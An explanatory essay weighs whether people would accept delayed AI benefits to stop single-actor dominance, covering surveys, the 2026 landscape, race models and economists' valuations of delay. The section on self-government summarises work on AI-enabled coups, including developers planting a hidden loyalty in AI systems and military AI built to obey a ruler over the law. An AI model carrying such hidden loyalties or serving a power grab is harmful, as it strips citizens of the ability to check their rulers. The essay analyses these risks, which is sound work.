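# Would the public give up AI's benefits to stop one country or company from dominating it?

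## What single-actor dominance of AI means and what preventing it could cost

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring new medicines and faster economic growth, but it could also give great power to whoever controls it. Some people argue that no single country or company should control the most advanced AI, even if preventing that means later cures or slower growth.

Single-actor dominance means that one country, company or small group controls the most capable AI, and others can neither match nor check that control. A company whose model is the best for six months has a lead, but it isn't dominant, because others may catch up. A company that nobody can catch also isn't dominant if courts and regulators can still restrain it. Concentration of power is a wider term for a shift of economic, political or military power to so few people that others can no longer hold them to account.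 Dominance of AI is one way this could happen, and the main fear is that it would leave voters unable to remove or restrain those in charge.

The harm that prevention could do is easiest to see in medicine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a rule delays a cure by two years, patients it would have saved die in the meantime, and nobody can identify them in advance. The harm from slower growth is spread more thinly, since it lowers nearly everyone's income.

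Amodei wants to slow down anyway, but for safety reasons. He worries that developers might lose control of their systems and that criminals might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone who accepts a delay for those reasons has not necessarily agreed to one to stop a single company or country from dominating AI. Polls about slowing AI usually mix the two motives, so they are limited evidence of whether the public would accept a delay to prevent dominance.

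### A company, one's own country or a rival

Surveys often ask about "control of AI" without saying whose. The answer may depend heavily on that.

If one company dominates AI, unelected managers control the technology. Citizens have some remedies if the company is domestic, since their government can regulate it, split it up or take it over. But a takeover may only shift the dominance to the government. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from North America. More than 60% of the experts thought that nationalising a leading AI developer would concentrate the ability to build such systems.

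Dominance by one's own country is harder to object to, because the objector may share in the gains. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every mental task. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Those assumptions might lead the United States to race, but if both are true, a rival also has strong reason to act before the United States gets there. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race itself raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. Their argument depends on these assumptions, and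 a rival government that doubted the advantage would be decisive would have less reason to strike.

Trying to stop a rival country from dominating AI could bring the public its benefits sooner, because the obvious way to stop a rival is to go faster. Amodei accepts that, under his own proposal, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, Qian warns, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to any limit on speed. For Beijing, the rival is the United States. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

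An American could consistently accept slower growth to restrain a company, reject it if the United States would lose its lead, and favour faster development to stop China from dominating. A question about "any single country" combines the last two cases, and respondents who agree may well be picturing only China.

### Who leads in late 2026

Three American companies hold the top places on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Fable scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.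 Some of the gap in scores comes from tests recently added to the index, which suit Chinese models less well.

Income from AI is similarly concentrated. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Leading AI companies* by the research group Epoch AI. A few companies also own most of the chips that run AI, though some of these companies are different. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

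No single company dominates AI, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough to overtake one another. The United States comes closer to dominance as a country, but rankings have changed quickly. Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). A lead of some months becomes dominance only if followers can no longer close it. That could happen if AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, which Amodei believes has begun.

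Experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. In the survey that Brandt and Segal describe, 46% expected only two or three to have that ability by 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other organisations to have it. Few placed themselves in the middle. Even the more concentrated outcome would not strictly be single-actor dominance, since more than one actor could build such AI.

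Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared stronger than its best model at the time. Staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models well beyond their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

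The November report depends on unnamed insiders, but Anthropic's disclosure in August supports the report's general point. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from published scores how far ahead a company is. The company may not know precisely either. Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

### Ways to prevent dominance, and what each might delay

**Slowing the leader** has the clearest downside. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider international arrangement. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. People would keep the models they already have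 but lose benefits that depend on better ones, such as drug discovery and the growth that comes from faster research.

However, a slowdown that binds everyone equally keeps the leader ahead. A slowdown would prevent dominance only if it held the leader back more than its followers or stopped anyone from reaching a point where the others could never catch up.

Slowing the release of AI models looks like the worst available way to prevent dominance. The public waits for the benefits while the company keeps the capability, and the company's lead may grow if it goes on using the unreleased model to build the next one. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There may be excellent safety reasons for such a delay.

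**Sharing access.** A developer could publish its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it. More than 65% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a major release of this kind would spread the ability to build advanced AI. Hospitals and small firms might get useful tools sooner. But a company that must give away its best models has less reason to spend billions developing them, which puts the next generation of models at risk. Criminals could also use the shared models. A milder policy would require the leading developer to sell access to everyone on equal terms. This would preserve its revenue but do little to reduce its power, because it could still cut customers off.

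**Breaking up a dominant firm** under antitrust law might sacrifice few of AI's benefits, or even speed progress. If the firm has been keeping competitors away from customers or chips, ending that should bring new products sooner and at lower prices. But the largest models need enormous amounts of computing power, and smaller companies might be slower to assemble it, which could delay progress. That risk looks modest for now because the top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, though it expects they may take a much larger share within a few years.

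Competition between AI companies can weaken safety limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over safety limits, and how OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours later. With more companies in the market, a customer who dislikes one company's limits can more easily find another company without them. People who support antitrust action may therefore be giving up some safety without giving up any growth.

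**A joint international project.** Several countries could build the most advanced AI together and govern it jointly. Negotiating the project and holding back national ones in the meantime could cause a long delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei had already argued that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's aim is also safety, but a joint project would face the same wait, which would delay both medical and economic gains.

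An international agreement would not necessarily disperse power either. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 43% expected a binding treaty to concentrate the ability to build advanced AI, perhaps because they were thinking of the treaties that limit who may own nuclear weapons. A joint project would be the most powerful AI developer in the world. Whether it counted as single-actor dominance would depend on whether its members could inspect and overrule one another in practice.

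### Concern, principle and price

People can be concerned about a problem, and agree with a principle or policy for addressing it, without accepting the trade-offs once they are stated. In July 2026, YouGov polled 1,275 American adults for the Little Tech Association, a group of smaller technology companies with an obvious interest in the result. Axios reported in *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* that 71% said tech companies have too much power and 68% favoured using existing antitrust law against them. The reported questions did not mention any downside to that policy, so they don't show how many of the 68% would still favour it if it meant waiting three years longer for a new cancer drug.

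Agreement with a principle can be nearly useless as evidence when the principle is hard to reject. On the forum LessWrong, a user called mikko suggested that public opinion is probably not holding back international control of AI, since people already distrust unilateral control and would accept slower national progress. In reply, a commenter guessed, probably correctly, that respondents would give 6 or 7 out of 7 to the claim that no single country should have sole control of "literally anything ever". Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, raises such scores further.

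A forced-choice question deals with part of this problem by making people pick between two options, one of which often has a drawback. It might ask whether they prefer a treatment in 2032 from a company that controls the best AI, or the same treatment in 2035 with control spread among several companies. Respondents can't simply agree with a statement, and they have to accept the three-year delay if they choose dispersed control.

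A conjoint experiment can estimate how long a wait people will tolerate. Each respondent chooses between two packages, which might differ in who controls the AI, when the treatment arrives and how fast incomes grow. Researchers vary these features at random to work out how much each one affects the choice. They can then estimate willingness to pay, the largest loss of money, health or time a person would accept to obtain something. Other randomised experiments give different groups different information or wording and compare their answers. Economic models instead calculate when a delay would be worthwhile under given assumptions, and they include people's actual wishes only if the modeller adds them.

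All the survey methods record stated preference, which is what people say they would choose. Revealed preference is what their actual choices show. The two can differ because of hypothetical bias, the tendency to accept larger sacrifices in a survey than in real life. For example, people may accept delays to medical treatment more readily in a survey because their answers don't delay anyone's treatment.

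Behaviour is better evidence in principle, but it is hard to interpret here. In the YouGov poll, 72% had used AI in the past three months, while fewer than one in five trusted the big technology companies to manage its development. People who keep using AI may still mean what they say about power, because a person who gives up a chatbot loses its help at once and makes no noticeable difference to which company leads. People can only keep control dispersed by acting together, through laws and governments, so an individual's use of AI is weak evidence of what that person would vote to give up.

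## Why one actor's control of AI could threaten self-government

Governments answer to their people partly because they depend on them. Someone has to collect the taxes, guard the prisons and drive the tanks, and any of these people can refuse. The main argument against single-actor dominance is that AI could end this dependence. It has five steps:

1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of workers, officials and soldiers.
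2. AI could do the work of all three.
3. A ruler who doesn't need people can ignore their refusal to cooperate.
4. A lead in AI may feed on itself, leaving one actor with far more of this power than anyone else.
5. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that becomes very hard to reverse.

Historical evidence is directly relevant only to the claim that rulers have needed cooperation. The later steps in the argument are forecasts, and experts disagree most about whether a lead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead.

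### Rulers have needed other people

Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Political scientists therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the other officers will do. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, applies this research to AI. It argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. These safeguards work only because a plotter needs many people to go along.

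Rulers have needed workers too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain between workers and the owners of capital. Governments that rely on oil revenue need taxpayers less and tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so economic dependence can't be the only thing that keeps a government accountable. Scholars still debate how much mass conscription helped bring about democracy.

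Rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation has never guaranteed decent government. The Khmer Rouge needed people to carry out its orders, and it still killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. History supports the more modest claim that needing cooperation limits what rulers can do and gives others a way to remove them.

### What AI could replace

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to Hadshar. Any of these workers could resign, strike or talk to a journalist. An organisation whose work was done by copies of an AI model would need to persuade very few people that its aims were acceptable. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize from a person. If AI could do all economically valuable work, most people would no longer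 have leverage from refusing to work.

Hadshar cites AI researchers who give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human task by 2047, an estimate made before the rapid progress of 2026. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable. Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level, it would concentrate power only moderately, within the range already seen in history.

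However, a ruler wouldn't have to automate every job to stop depending on people who could refuse orders. The ruler would only have to replace soldiers, police and the officials in some important ministries, and this might happen well before full automation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI is faster and may be cheaper. Replacing the workers whose taxes and strikes matter to a government would take much longer.

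*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged large databases and gaps in oversight. These features don't necessarily depend on advanced or accurate AI. A surveillance database helps a ruler find opponents, but the ruler still needs people to arrest them.

### When refusal stops being a check

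Even brutal governments employ people who may refuse an order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that this limits how repressive autocracies can be, and that AI would remove the limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that they could leave too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people operate an army of drones without anyone else's help.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people carry out a coup that once would have required thousands of accomplices. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him or her instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which later systems might inherit. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's at strategy,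 weapons development or cyberattack.

Voters could also lose power without a coup. In the interview, Hadshar describes a United States that still holds elections, in which candidates compete over payments to citizens who no longer work. People are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. If AI companies also supplied most of the government's revenue, officials would have less reason to care about anyone else. Stead and Hobbs's definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both cases. It has three conditions: AI gives an actor power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A very rich AI company meets only part of this definition.

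This step's weakest assumption is that AI will obey. Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps with a legal panel able to switch them off. But whoever controls the training decides what the AI will refuse. A dominant developer could change every copy of a model at once, without having to overcome the separate consciences of thousands of conscripts.

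*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who fears concentrated control of AI should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Those means could fail if people can no longer refuse to cooperate. Whether they would fail depends on decisions about weapons, government systems and access to AI, most of which countries have yet to make.

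### Whether a lead feeds on itself

If AI can do AI research, the company with the best AI also has the best researchers, and it can run as many as its chips allow. Its next model should then arrive sooner and widen its lead. Amodei warns that this could produce a runaway advantage. Hadshar also thinks this is possible, but accepts that the feedback loop may be weak or fade early enough for others to catch up.

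Market evidence is mixed on whether one actor could control AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that competition in foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run, has been lively over the past three years, but it sees lasting risks to competition elsewhere in the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Chip companies normally want many customers, which helps smaller AI developers. But a government with authority over the supply chain can cut off its rivals, as the United States has partly done to China.

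A dominant actor might also outgrow everyone else, though probably slowly. An economy that began with a quarter of world output and grew by 20% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would need about 37 years to reach 99% of world output. Others would have decades to copy the technology or refuse to trade. The danger is much greater if AI makes growth several times faster than 20% a year and the leader can keep its methods secret.

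Experts are divided too. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey that Brandt and Segal describe, the 54% who expected dispersal by 2035 narrowly outnumbered those who expected concentration. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider for this question, and someone who expected a balance between Washington and Beijing would have chosen the concentrated end.

CFR recruited by email among its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. About a third of the respondents did not complete every section. Among those who gave their details, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science, and 41% were 65 or older. Age mattered a great deal:

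| Age | Respondents | Expected concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32% |

About 57% of those aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so the majority expecting dispersal came from the oldest group. Younger experts aren't necessarily better forecasters, but inviting different experts could easily have reversed the overall result. The experts agreed much more about institutions, with only 5% thinking that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

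Spreading AI among many developers would not by itself protect self-government. The LessWrong post points out that automation moves income and power from workers to owners even when many companies compete. Amodei similarly argues that several states could each have advanced AI, be unable to conquer one another, and still repress their own people. Preventing one actor from dominating AI would remove one danger, but citizens could still lose power to their own governments and employers.

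### Why the result might be permanent

Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, allies changed sides, workers went on strike or a foreign army arrived. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal AI could replace the generals and senior officials who might otherwise turn against a leader. Automation would make strikes ineffective. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could leave no foreign power able to challenge the regime, and AI systems could keep applying a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Citizens might also become too dependent on the regime's AI to switch it off.

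No historical case tests this argument, and its proponents are not certain of it. Hadshar describes the detailed reasoning about harms as more brittle than the common-sense objection to giving a handful of people control of the future. AI might also fail to do what its operators want, and a would-be dictator who feared this would have good reason not to rely on it. It may be too strong to call any government permanent, but a regime that nobody could remove for a century would be bad enough.

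A large sacrifice is defensible because one actor's control of AI could become permanent. A delayed medicine arrives eventually, but people might never recover the power to remove their rulers. A modest probability of that loss could justify some delay, though how much depends on the harm people would suffer while waiting.

### The case for a leader with a wide margin

A developer that fears being overtaken has an incentive to cut its safety tests short, while one without rivals could take as long as it liked. Hadshar accepts that a sole developer might therefore be less likely to lose control of its AI, and that a world dominated by one country would have no wars between great powers. These are large benefits, and supporters of dispersed control have to count losing them as a disadvantage.

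Rivals who expect the winner to dominate them will take greater risks to avoid losing, so the period before anyone has a safe lead could be the least cautious. It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough, since the people Qian asked in Washington could not name a figure. And because a leader is careful mainly about harms it would suffer itself, it has much more reason to avoid losing control of its AI than to avoid using that AI to control other people.

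### The case for a democratic leader

If someone is going to lead in AI, most people in democracies would rather it not be an authoritarian state. Amodei argues this most forcefully, pointing out that China is second in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. He compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Defending against AI-guided drones and cyberattacks would require comparably good AI, so democracies that held back might be unable to resist. He wants a coalition of democracies to lead, sharing chips with each other and denying them to adversaries. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from those controls, though that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

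This is a strong argument against Chinese dominance but a weaker one for American dominance, and Amodei himself gives much of the counterargument. After the Chinese Communist Party, he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the next most serious risk, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around its own safeguards. He also lists AI companies as a risk. *From Democracies to Autocracies* supports the worry, since the features that assist authoritarian rule do not neatly match the type of government that uses them.

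A country that is democratic today also might not remain so after decades of unmatched power. Even if the United States did, most of the world's people can't vote in its elections, so its dominance would leave Brazilians and Indians, for example, under a government they could not remove. A coalition whose members could restrain one another would partly address these problems, provided the United States did not control it.

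### The case for few holders

Some capabilities are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Amodei notes that biological attacks favour the attacker, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people. If each holder of such a capability independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the annual risk would be 1% with one holder and about 18% with 20. The least careful holder matters most, and a larger group is more likely to include a very careless one.

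The economist Basu gives a counterexample from nuclear history in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable*. Atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. Basu argues that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others had the bomb, and that AI may follow the same logic. But this is a single case from the last days of a world war, and the argument applies only to states. Deterrence requires knowing whom to retaliate against and being able to threaten something they fear losing, so it would do little against a small group that released a virus anonymously.

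The better reply is that there are many options between giving AI to one holder and giving it to everyone. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to letting a handful of private companies decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI. Hadshar suggests sharing capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Having a few holders who could inspect one another would keep most of the protection against misuse while providing a check on each holder. But someone would have to choose the holders, and that regulator could also become too powerful.

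### Restraint and the rival

If one country holds back on AI, another may take the lead. Critics of a moratorium often add that racing is each state's best choice whatever the others do, so no agreement could last. If they are right, public willingness to accept a slowdown would matter little, because a government that slowed down would only let another country dominate instead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, using a game-theoretic model. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. In the model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible. One state still wins in the end. If the winner raced, there is a 15%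 risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. If it paused, there is no such risk.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than losing a contest. A state does best to pause against a rival that pauses if

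C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. A lead or a sprint matters less when σ is high. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, in multiples of the value of a safe win, before pausing is the better choice. The leader in the table has an 88% chance of winning and the follower has 12%.

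| Situation | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The top row shows two evenly matched rivals. If a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race. If it costs more than 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust and inspection. Racing is therefore not always the best choice, but it is tempting because a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

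A clear lead makes a joint pause easier. In the model, the leader pauses alone once the cost passes 1.4, and the follower joins above 3.6. Evenly matched rivals are certain to pause only above 8.9. This supports the claim that a leader with a wide margin has room to be cautious. But between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses while the follower races, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. Critics of unilateral restraint are right that it gives up some advantage, but the leader accepts this loss because racing would expose it to a greater one.

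These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Roussel and colleagues infer the 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers, and a real pause would not reduce it to zero. They acknowledge that a real race would unfold over many moves, might involve more than two states, and might continue after the first success. The model also uses s to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. It therefore can't represent a government that believes it can race quickly and safely, which is probably what many governments believe. It also doesn't include voters or elections.

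Roussel and colleagues model loss of control, not dominance, and this is the more serious limitation for self-government. Even after a joint pause, one state wins, and at W = 1 the other gets nothing. A moratorium could fully prevent loss of control and still leave one country in charge of the most capable AI. An enforceable agreement to share the technology would help with both problems by lowering W. The loser would have less to fear from the winner, and both states would have less to gain from racing.

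## What delay would cost and when it would be worth paying

Restraining AI makes sense only if people would gain more from restraint than they would lose by waiting for medicines and higher incomes. Governments make similar comparisons when they decide whether to pay for safer roads or cleaner air. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what many people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not on what anyone would accept to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly that figure.

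### What a 1% risk of death is worth

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, reasons as follows:

1. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million.
2. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
3. American output is about $85,000 per person, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's worth.
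4. If the danger lies within the next two decades, they could spread the payment over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

The 5% figure assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. To drop that assumption, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. If the person spends x on safety, the remaining risk of extinction is

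δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. Jones starts with a 1% risk that arrives in ten years and assumes that spending could remove up to half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also assumes that the person choosing how much to spend places no value on future generations. In this baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best choice averages 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations justify spending at least 1%.

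These results look too high given Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person but cut the risk of death by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, a 1% risk would justify no spending in the baseline, though a 5% risk would still justify some. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The simpler calculation, in which removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000, doesn't have this problem.

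Delaying AI is one way to trade output for safety. In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on safety is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. Similarly, a delay that barely reduced the chance of dominance would not be worth the lost output, however much people feared dominance.

### Why growth should be easier to give up than health

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI's benefits. In the paper's model, without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, incomes grow by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies.

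The answer depends heavily on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of income is worth the same. At γ = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking for each set of benefits:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
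|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average. A year is worth 6 now, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, so even unlimited wealth makes each year only a sixth better. But halving the death rate doubles the average life to 200 years. Longer life doesn't have these diminishing returns, and it directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Large cuts in mortality can therefore justify a lot of risk, though growth alone justifies little.

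The same function gives a rough estimate of the loss from delay. If a jump from 2% to 10% growth comes one year late, a person with 40 years left to live loses the equivalent of about seven weeks of life at γ = 2, or about six months at γ = 1. Both figures are illustrative and ignore discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits that come later.

If γ is 2 or more, as economists often assume, people should give up AI's economic gains more readily than its medical ones. This should hold whether they fear extinction or dominance, because the prediction is about what they would lose. It should be strongest in rich countries, since, as Jones points out, poorer people gain more from extra consumption and should take greater risks to get it. We could therefore infer little about Nigerians from a poll showing that Americans don't mind slower growth.

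Survey respondents may not fully separate economic growth from better health, since growth also pays for hospitals. People who expect neither benefit from AI will find both easy to give up. A conjoint experiment could measure how much respondents value each benefit separately.

In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether the best response to AI risk might be to slow down or to concentrate on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Exempting medical AI from a slowdown would avoid much of the harm of delay. It would be easy to exempt a specialised system that predicts how proteins fold, but harder with a general model that helps both biologists and weapons designers.

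### The lives lost while waiting

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligence, makes the most detailed argument that delaying it would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die if nothing is done.

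His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

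Few people propose never building superintelligence, so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. He calculates, for example, that if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait eight months when it is 20%, and wait more than nine years when it is 50%. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the last two waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. His argument therefore allows a long delay if the danger is great and waiting reduces it. He favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly, because researchers will learn most once they can test the actual system.

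His equations also show how much life people lose by waiting when the launch carries no risk. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year. If AI would have given each of them 20 extra years, the average person loses half a year of life to a one-year delay. If it would have given them 1,360 extra years, the average loss is 34 years.

However, 2.5% is too high for a short delay, because it comes from assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying, whatever their age. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay would lose the average person about 0.15 years of life if AI adds 20 years, and about 10 years if it adds 1,360. The second loss is still very large. Bostrom expects clinical trials to hold back medical progress before superintelligence arrives, and the loss would be smaller if they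 remained the main obstacle afterwards.

The loss would also fall unevenly. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may well die during a two-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly won't. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most reason to want superintelligence soon. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that many old people would mind missing a cure, though they might still accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

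### Replies to the argument from lives lost

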